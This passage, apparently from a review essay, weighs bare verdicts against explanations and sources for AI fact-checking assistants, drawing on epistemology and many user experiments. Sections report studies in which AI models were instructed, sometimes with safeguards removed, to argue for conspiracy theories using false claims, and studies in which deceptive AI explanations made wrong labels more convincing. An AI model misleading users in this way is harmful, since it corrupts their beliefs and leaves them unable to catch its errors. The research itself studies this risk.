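1. The assistant is more reliable than the user.
2. When lay users judge the steps, they add more errors than they remove.
3. A known track record is enough to tell users how far to trust a verdict.

If these are true, users will do best with a verdict and a statement of how often the assistant is right.

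Jain and colleagues' assistant beat unaided people on average, but it may not beat a nurse who asks about a familiar drug or a resident who asks about an event on their own street. Users need a way to recognise the claims they can judge better than the assistant.

Levy makes the strongest case that laypeople add errors. On subjects where real expertise exists, plausible but misleading material is abundant, and people without training can't reliably identify it. To show that effort doesn't solve the problem, Levy cites research on a large conspiracy forum whose active members spent a lot of time assessing their sources, and on groups opposed to Covid-19 masks that held data analysis tutorials. In the 2025 paper, Levy adds that people who think they have found a serious problem in expert testimony should usually conclude that the mistake is their own.

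This advice concerns expert consensus, however, and an assistant's verdict is at best a report of that consensus. Levy accepts that laypeople must do some "shallow research", which means consulting reliable sources written for non-experts to find out whom to believe. Someone who encounters David Irving's Holocaust denial, for example, can read the Wikipedia article on Irving and a popular book by the historian Richard Evans, and need not search the German archives. Source links make this research easier. Levy's argument therefore counts against asking users to weigh raw evidence, but it supports showing them which sources the assistant relied on.

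Levy also recommends what he calls exploratory inquiry, in which people study the evidence to understand the expert view, without expecting to overturn it. The model is a school experiment on Hooke's law, where pupils who get the wrong result blame their own technique. Repeated failures to confirm the expert view can still count against it, but only slowly. Users could read an assistant's explanation this way and learn why a claim is false. But Hooke's law is far more reliable than the verdict of an assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time, and users who always blamed themselves when they disagreed with the assistant would never catch its mistakes.

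In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) object to the account of deference in Levy's book *Bad Beliefs*. They argue that to defer rationally, people must tell good authorities from bad ones, which takes some of the critical thinking Levy discourages. Their example, borrowed from the book, is a group of 19th-century colonial explorers who deferred to others on many subjects, including navigation, but would not listen to outsiders and so rejected life-saving advice about diet from indigenous people. Levy replied that he had never defended uncritical deference, because ordinary vigilance already makes people selective. Both sides accept that people must choose whom to believe, and a verdict without sources gives them little help with that choice.

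Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. It is hard for novices to judge past answers in a field they don't understand, but Goldman pointed out that some answers become easy to check later. In 2001 only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a patient can tell whether a treatment worked.

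For many claims, such as whether a politician said something, users may never find out whether the assistant's verdict was right, so auditors have to establish its track record. Their results depend on the claims they chose to test, and can go out of date when the company releases a new model. Goldman accepts that novices can infer that people trained by proven experts are probably competent too. A new model may likewise have its predecessor's strengths, but it can also fail in new ways.

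Even a reliable, current track record gives every verdict the same probability of being correct. Users who relied on it alone would be in Ana's position, well calibrated but unable to tell which verdicts were wrong. Separate records for each kind of claim would help, as would a confidence score for each verdict, but users still couldn't check an individual case.

### Unknown records, contested claims and disputes

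Users often know nothing about an assistant's track record. Hardwig accepts that if people can't find out who the experts are, they can't rationally defer to them. A bare verdict from an unfamiliar assistant puts users in roughly that position. If the assistant names its sources, users may at least recognise a public health agency or a newspaper they have good reason to trust.

When experts disagree about a claim, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend judgement or admit that they are choosing on some non-rational basis. Goldman would let them consider which side has more experts, but only if they also account for how reliable and independent those experts are. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to settle such disagreements. An assistant that answers "false" conceals the disagreement, while one that sets out the technical arguments and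 asks users to choose gives them a task they probably can't do. It would be more useful for the assistant to say that experts disagree and who is on each side.

The public disputes some claims that experts agree on. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi has argued that laypeople lose their warrant for believing experts if they don't see those experts answer objections, even poor ones. If he is right, an assistant would need to show replies to popular counter-arguments as well as evidence for its verdict. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy disputes Joshi's argument.

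The case for showing only verdicts is weakest when someone wants to dispute one. Suppose an assistant tells thousands of people that a shopkeeper's account of a robbery is false. Knowing that the assistant is right 88% of the time doesn't help the shopkeeper, since this verdict may be among the 12% it gets wrong. To challenge the verdict, the shopkeeper needs to know which report the assistant relied on and how it interpreted that report.

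Even Hardwig, who leaves the final decision to experts, expects laypeople to be able to raise objections with them. Levy gives the example of AIDS activists who learned the language of virology so that researchers would listen, and made the research more inclusive as a result. The shopkeeper may also have evidence that the assistant never found, and in that case the assistant is not the more reliable of the two. An assistant could allow for such cases by showing its steps only to readers who ask.

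## Explained fact-checks compared with bare labels

Professional fact-checkers were deciding how much of their work to show long before AI assistants existed. Readers see their conclusions both as short labels on social media posts and as full articles, so researchers can compare bare verdicts with explained ones.

### How fact-checkers show their work

Many fact-checking organisations sign the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), and independent assessors test each applicant against 31 criteria. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires signatories to describe their sources in "enough detail that readers can replicate their work", unless that would endanger a source. They must link to online sources, use primary sources where they can, and normally check each key part of a claim against more than one named source. They must also disclose interests that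 might affect a source's evidence. Each fact-check must give the evidence that seems to support the claim as well as the evidence against it. Signatories publish their methods and a corrections policy, which gives people a way to complain.

Most of Grok's public replies on X would fail the sourcing rule.

The code does not require a rating, but many fact-checkers add one. PolitiFact, a US organisation, uses six, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". On social media, people may see only the label. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) points out that platforms' warning labels often show only the result, and users have to visit a separate website to read the reasons.

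### Labels and explanations in experiments

Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 studies of political fact-checks, with 20,963 participants in total. Fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.29 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who saw a fact-check would hold a more accurate belief than about 61% of people who did not. The effect was weaker when fact-checks used a "truth scale" such as PolitiFact's, refuted only part of a claim, or covered campaign statements. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also reduced it.

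The result for truth scales comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, so it may not count against labels. Scales may also weaken corrections by encouraging nuance. In an experiment with 537 people, Tang and colleagues found that finer indicators of credibility led to more nuanced opinions than a true-or-false indication. A nuanced opinion counts as a weak correction if the claim is plainly false, but it is the right response to a partly true claim, such as the windmill claim read literally.

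An earlier meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy (reported in PsyPost, 2018) found that a coherent alternative account of what happened corrected beliefs better than a rating of a statement's accuracy or an appeal to a source's credentials. One explanation is that a label telling people only that a story is false gives them no other account of the events, so the false one may continue to influence them.

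An explanation can be short enough for a social media post. Some researchers had worried that repeating a claim to tag it as false would backfire by making it more familiar, and that a detailed refutation would not fit where people saw the claim. Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues therefore tested refutations of up to 140 characters, or roughly 25 words, in *The effectiveness of short-format refutational fact-checks*. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, these refutations reduced the influence of false tweets on people's opinions more than simple retractions did, and Vraga and colleagues found the same.

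An explanation's content affects how long it works. In two experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, people partly returned to their old beliefs after every kind of correction, but least after corrections that gave both the false detail and the true one. In the later test, belief in the false headlines was about 0.2 standard deviations lower with this format than with the next best.

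Other studies found no benefit from explaining. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of work on false beliefs about the brain, describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues. After each myth, some participants read only "This statement is false", while others also read an explanation averaging 56 words. The two corrections worked equally well, and still did a week and a month later. The review calls the result "highly puzzling". Perhaps people readily take an experimenter's word on a subject where they have no side to defend.

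Links to explanations may do even less. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK. Short corrections from other users had little effect on belief, and adding a link to a fact-check made little difference.

The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* concludes that debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason. Most of the evidence supports this, though the advantage is often small. However, Tang and colleagues note that a meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues linked longer and more complex wording to weaker corrections.

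### Community Notes

On X, volunteers can write notes that add context to misleading posts, and an algorithm displays those that users with differing viewpoints rate as helpful. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) compared real notes with bare flags. In the study, 1,810 Americans saw 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw no fact-checks. For the others, each misleading post carried a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a note explaining what was wrong. Participants rated how misleading each post was and how much they trusted the fact-check. The table gives the results, with changes in percentage points relative to the group that saw no fact-checks.

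| Measure | Expert flag | Community flag | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the fact-check, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Rise in how misleading the misleading posts seemed | 7.1 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Fall in how misleading the other posts seemed | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Overall improvement in telling them apart | 6.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

Participants trusted the notes most, and notes were best at helping them recognize misleading posts. Flags helped more with accurate posts, apparently because participants inferred that a post without a flag had been checked and found accurate. The overall improvement is roughly the average of the two rows above it, and on that measure the difference between notes and expert flags could easily be due to chance. Measuring only trust, or only belief in misleading posts, would have made the notes look clearly better.

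Participants in this experiment could safely infer that an unflagged post was not misleading, because every misleading post had a flag. The same inference would be a mistake on a real platform, where most posts go unchecked. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes earlier work by Pennycook and colleagues, who found that marking true headlines as "verified" removed this problem. An assistant that answers every question also largely avoids it, since it gives verdicts on true claims as well as false ones.

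The notes in the main experiment carried no explicit verdict. In a second experiment with 675 people, Drolsbach and colleagues added the label "misleading" to the notes, and participants told the two kinds of post apart slightly better. When the two experiments are combined, adding an explanation to the same community label raises trust by an estimated 5.4 points and overall accuracy by an estimated 2.5 points.

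Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust less among Trump supporters than among Biden supporters, and did not detectably raise it among people who said they rarely relied on fact-checks. However, notes helped readers more than flags did in identifying misleading posts that suited their own politics, which are the ones readers are most likely to believe.

The review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that the experiment did not include explanations by professionals, so it cannot show whether people prefer notes to such explanations. A more important limitation here, which Drolsbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that they never attached a flag or note to an accurate post.

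### When an AI does the fact-checking

In an experiment at Penn State University, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026, *When an AI Says It Is False*) assigned 291 US adults to six groups of roughly 49 people. Each group saw fact-checks attributed to either an AI or humans, in one of three versions. The evidence-based version cited information that contradicted the post, the feature-based version pointed out suspicious wording, and the "black box" version gave no reason.

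Participants trusted the AI and the humans about equally. Their trust reflected two opposing assumptions, that machines are objective and precise and that they lack human judgement. People were more likely to think of machines as lacking judgement when the checker cited evidence rather than commented on wording, even though they understood explanations that cited evidence better.

Users in the study preferred some explanation to none, according to the university's report, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026). In the report, Liao suggested that explanations may help people calibrate their trust. Testing that would require comparing people's trust in correct labels with their trust in wrong ones.

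The political pattern also appears with AI fact-checkers. In research the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reported in April, AI fact-checks lowered belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded to both about equally and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used fact-checks that were sometimes wrong. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants were asked whether each headline was accurate, and others whether they would share it. One group saw no fact-checks, another saw fact-checks written by people, and a third saw ChatGPT's fact-checks under every headline. A fourth group could click a button to see ChatGPT's fact-checks.

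ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and gave uncertain answers on 13. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. Discernment was 4.5 points lower when participants had to see ChatGPT's comments, a difference that could be due to chance.

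ChatGPT clearly did harm when it was wrong or unsure. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Weighted by their share of the headlines, these six account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. People did not catch the mistakes, even though ChatGPT gave them text as well as a verdict.

The difference between human and AI fact-checks is weak evidence about whether people trust machines, because the human ones could confirm true headlines and ChatGPT seldom did. A current assistant would probably do much better. The experiment also had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdicts without its comments, so it cannot show whether the comments made ChatGPT's errors more or less persuasive.

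When participants could use a button to open ChatGPT's comments on headlines, about half opened an average of 37 of the 40 comments, while the rest opened seven or eight. Participants believed false headlines more often when they had opened the comments, even when ChatGPT correctly called the headline false. This may only mean that they opened comments on headlines they already found believable.

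### AI dialogues about conspiracy theories

AI dialogues let researchers vary the content of an explanation while keeping much else the same. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

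To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the dialogue with parts removed, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The full dialogue lowered participants' belief in the theory by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it still said that the theory was false, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI used more stories and appeals to empathy instead, so even this weaker version offered more than a bare verdict.

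Removing the evidence was the only change that made a detectable difference. The dialogue worked about as well when the AI's replies were half as long, when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, and when the researchers presented it as a debate. These comparisons could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so smaller losses remain possible.

In the second experiment, some participants received a single message answering their own reasons for the belief, which is closer to what a verification assistant displays. The message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full dialogue and 1.4 for a chat on an unrelated subject. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, so most of the persuasion did not depend on conversation.

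Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared an explanation with a plain denial more directly, among 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In some conditions, an AI answered each person's own claim with tailored arguments. In another, it told people the claim was wrong, under instructions not to use counterevidence or reasoning.

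In the first experiment, people who received the tailored information ended up 4.1 points less certain of their claim than those who received the denial, and 3.7 points less inclined to believe that fraud had changed the result. In the second, the difference in certainty was 4.6 points, but the difference in belief about the result was 1.3 points and could be due to chance. People who received the denial in that experiment ended up as certain of their claims as a control group who chatted about cats and dogs. A version that tailored its arguments to people's values did not differ clearly from either the denial or the tailored information.

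These effects are small, and the comparison has two weaknesses. The denials came from GPT-4o and the tailored arguments from GPT-4 Turbo, so the two conditions differed in model as well as content. In the chat version of the first experiment, 15% of people dropped out of the tailored conversation, compared with 7% for the denial. But when Hopkins and colleagues assumed that everyone who dropped out had not changed their mind, the differences shrank only slightly.

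### The same method used for falsehoods

If people respond to evidence because they can tell good evidence from bad, an AI should have a harder time persuading them of a false theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Almost all the theories were false. The researchers allowed the AI to lie in the first, second and fourth experiments. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and how many of the AI's factual claims were false when it argued for the theory.

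| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

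When GPT-4o was free to lie, its arguments for and against the theory were about equally persuasive. Participants in the first two experiments rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative. Across all four experiments, however, in conversations where the AI followed its instructions, the ratings slightly favoured the arguments against it. Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check the truth of an AI's claims during a conversation.

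Debunking the theory had some advantages over promoting it. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When participants drafted social media posts, debunking affected what they were willing to share far more than promotion did. A second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief to below its starting level.

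Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people who talked to it under that instruction believed them 14 points less afterwards. Both results depend on how the model behaves, and neither suggests that users became better at spotting bad arguments.

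Accurate statements could still mislead. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, it raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. The AI could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out context, so a user who checked every quotation against its source would find nothing wrong.

These figures do not predict how often an ordinary verification assistant's mistakes would convince people, because such an assistant is not meant to deceive. But it also writes explanations supporting its wrong verdicts, as in the tea-bag case.

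### Belief change and calibration

In the experiments by Drolsbach and colleagues and by Hopkins and colleagues, a participant who believed every fact-check would have done well. Such studies show whether an explanation persuades people of something true or makes them trust the source, but they cannot show whether it helps people notice when the source is wrong.

If explanations change users' acceptance of right verdicts by Δ*a* and of wrong ones by Δ*b*, and the assistant's accuracy is *p*, then

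change in users' accuracy = *p* × Δ*a* − (1 − *p*) × Δ*b*

A study in which every fact-check is correct can estimate only Δ*a*. In the earlier example, the assistant was right 80% of the time and Δ*a* was 15 points. If users' acceptance of wrong verdicts stayed at 40%, their accuracy would rise from 68% to 80%. If that acceptance rose to 100%, their accuracy would stay at 68%, but they would no longer catch any of the assistant's mistakes. A study of correct fact-checks would show the same 15-point gain in both cases.

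When a fact-checker is almost never wrong, Δ*a* is nearly all that matters, so the experiments on labels and notes are a reasonable guide. They are a less reliable guide for chatbots that failed about a quarter of NPR's questions.

Wrong corrections persuade people. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports experiments with 1,944 people in the UK, 2,467 in Italy and 2,210 in Germany. Comments from ordinary users that called true news false lowered belief in it, just as correct comments lowered belief in false news. The strength of the correction did not detectably change either effect. DeVerna and colleagues found the same kind of harm from ChatGPT's errors.

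But neither DeVerna and colleagues nor Costello, Pelrine and colleagues included a group that saw the wrong conclusion without supporting text. Estimating Δ*b* requires showing people wrong verdicts both with and without an explanation.

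## Explanations written to support the verdict

Researchers compared wrong advice with and without explanations before language models could write convincing explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

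For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. For the logic questions, the researchers found no automated method that could write a reasonable explanation, so they wrote their own. They condensed a test-preparation book's argument for each right answer and made up an equally concise argument, in the same tone, for each wrong one. Participants therefore saw a short, competent argument for the AI's answer whether or not that answer was right.

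The explanations did not improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and everyone found out after each review whether they had been correct, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

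### Arguments for either answer

Language models can now write such arguments on request, for whichever answer they are given. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to argue both for and against a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. Both arguments cited Wikipedia, but the one against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, while the one for it ranked him third. Someone who knows little about baseball could not tell from the two texts which was right.

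The ratio Goldman used for testimony also applies to explanations. It is the probability of a convincing explanation if the verdict is right, divided by the probability of one if the verdict is wrong. If a model can always write a convincing explanation, the ratio is 1 and reading the explanation should not change the reader's confidence in the verdict.

An experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, allows a rough estimate of how much an explanation without contradictions should raise a reader's confidence in a verdict. They asked GPT-4o to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong one was. It produced an explanation every time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. An explanation was therefore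 1.33 times as likely to be free of contradictions when the answer was right (12/12 divided by 9/12). If an assistant is right 80% of the time, finding no contradiction raises the chance that a particular verdict is right to 84%. Finding a contradiction would be much stronger evidence that the verdict is wrong, but most of the explanations for wrong answers contained none.

The text helped participants even less in telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated on a seven-point scale how well each response justified its answer. When they saw an explanation without sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

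### Explanations or search results

Si and colleagues tested whether people check claims better with an explanation or with the passages it was based on. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset of statements written to fool people, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, was right on 78% of the claims when given the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and 59.5% when given none.

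The table shows how often people's answers matched ChatGPT's verdict. People who saw only the claim, the passages or the two opposing arguments were not told the verdict, so for them a match just means they reached the same answer.

| What people saw | Matched right verdicts | Matched wrong verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Ten passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
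| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

Overall, people were about as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and explanations took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with explanations were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing and worse than the 49% they would have scored with no help.

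If people behaved the same way with other assistants, they would do better with passages when the assistant was right less than about 70% of the time, and better with explanations when it was right more often. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages.

Two-sided arguments reduced overreliance but also lost some of the benefit of correct verdicts. Participants usually chose the side that seemed stronger, and ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side at all, which made the choice easy. In about a quarter of the reasons they gave, participants noted that both arguments supported the same answer.

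People who saw the passages along with the explanation took as long as people who saw only the passages. Adding the passages to the explanation lowered acceptance of wrong verdicts from 65% to 57%, but with 16 people per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. In Warren and colleagues' windmill experiment, where quoted evidence was always on the screen, explanations did not raise overreliance.

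Participants also wrote down their reason for each answer. When they saw only an explanation and correctly overruled it, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When participants wrongly overruled an explanation, they were mostly guessing or relying on what they thought they knew. One participant who had toured Alcatraz thought they remembered hearing about a music room for well-behaved prisoners, but no such room existed.

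Most errors are harder to see than the one about Hughes. When the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed to check a claim, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%. A reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell that a passage is missing.

People in this experiment followed wrong verdicts that came with explanations, but they might have followed the verdicts just as often without the explanations. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict on its own, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations were the cause.

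### Explained answers and bare answers

Kim and colleagues did include bare answers. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, an assistant the researchers had invented. Theta gave four right answers and four wrong ones. In each group of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with three clickable sources and one with both.

| What Theta showed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
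|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right without help, so the wrong answers were often what participants would have guessed anyway.

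When no sources were given, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Taken alone, the second increase could be due to chance, and it had less room to grow because people already accepted most of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Explanations also raised people's confidence in both cases and made them much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, people wrote a follow-up question 65% of the time if it gave only its answer and 28% of the time if it included an explanation.

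These figures do not show that explanations make people less accurate. By the earlier formula, if the assistant were right 80% of the time, people would score 58% with bare answers, 66% with explanations, 65% with sources and 69% with both. If it were right only half the time, as in the experiment, they would do best with sources alone, at 53%. Explanations may help partly because a one-sentence reply looks odd to people used to chatbots. In their comments, 28 participants wrote that they had rejected answers that came without an explanation.

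Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, which an explanation could hardly do because GPT-4o wrote each one to fit the answer. Other people had written the linked pages, which were mostly accurate and could contradict the answer. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general.

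Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers, but only modestly. To support the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, one explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, which occurred on only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

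In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation makes a wrong verdict more persuasive. They had GPT-3, an even older model, complete "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for news headlines and trivia statements, then selected one honest and one deceptive explanation for each. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw either a true-or-false label alone or a label with an explanation, and could then change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong.

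For headlines, the explanations made the wrong labels more persuasive. Labeling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Labeling a true headline false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Participants who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first answer, were not detectably better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline about it when it came with a deceptive explanation.

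For trivia, adding explanations to wrong labels had no detectable further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and will accept a label without an explanation, which would also fit the experiment on neuromyths, where corrections with explanations worked no better than those without. However, the trivia materials had problems. One example in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

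The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did. If people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, honest explanations had less room to change them, so the deceptive ones were not necessarily better arguments.

Danry and colleagues also found that people believed false headlines less when the explanation did not logically support the label. In one such explanation, GPT-3 defended a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour. The effect did not appear for true headlines that GPT-3 had called false. As with the contradictions in Theta's answers, people could catch some errors that were visible in the text.

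### Length and confidence

An explanation can also change how sure people are of an answer without giving them any information about whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied this with 301 participants and three models: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. For the multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave each option, took the most likely option as its answer, and prompted the model again to explain that answer. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's own probability.

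People who saw the models' normal explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. They were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' own probabilities were. The probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations did not convey it.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's confidence, with hesitant language for low-confidence answers, people became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can therefore help people judge a verdict's reliability if its wording reflects that reliability, which does not happen when a model simply writes the best case it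 can.

Most of the explanations in these experiments came from models that are now very old. Kim and colleagues reproduced the main result of Si and colleagues with GPT-4o, which is newer but still several generations behind current models. They showed each display to 308 people instead of 16. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in their conspiracy experiments that newer models can also argue persuasively for false conclusions.

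If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will lose the clue that participants in the ChatGPT experiment relied on most, and the remaining mistakes will be harder to catch.

### Explanations that people can check

Some explanations do help people catch mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that they do so only when they let people verify the answer, and uses a maze as its main example. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding the path.

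Many problems in computer science are like this, with solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

How much a person can check depends on the question as well as the explanation. If the path shown runs through a wall, the maze may still have an exit by another path. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit proves little, and the person would need to see the shortest path to each.

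The same is true of claims. One reliable recording can prove that a politician said something, but it is much harder to prove that something never happened or that a list is complete. Si and colleagues used the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. ChatGPT listed nine tours and correctly concluded that the evidence did not support the claim, but nothing on the screen could prove that there had been no others, and one participant who had also read the passages still judged the claim true.

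By the same argument, some common kinds of explanation help little. Highlighting the cheerful words in a film review, for example, does not show that the review is positive, since the reviewer may have praised the special effects but hated the film. A passage from a trusted source that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm is more useful, because it lets a reader confirm the answer.

On this view, an explanation can be useful for a single decision without being faithful. People often find an answer by intuition and then work out a justification that others can still check. A model's explanation is likewise no worse for being written after the verdict, provided that readers can test what it says. The distinction matters because people easily mistake a justification for an account of how the model reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people as they used ChatGPT, nine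 took its responses to be at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The question of faithfulness also arises with reasoning traces.

*In Search of Verifiability* supports its claim with a table of 29 earlier results. It classifies five of them as cases where the explanations allowed verification, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear benefit of this kind from explanations. However, the paper classified the explanations when the results were already known. One of the five, a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also disputed, because Bansal and colleagues had listed it as a case where the AI would have done better alone.

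### The cost of checking

People may not check an answer even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice. In this account, people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI against what they would gain by being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking does not seem worth the effort.

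A simple version of this idea is that people check when

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*

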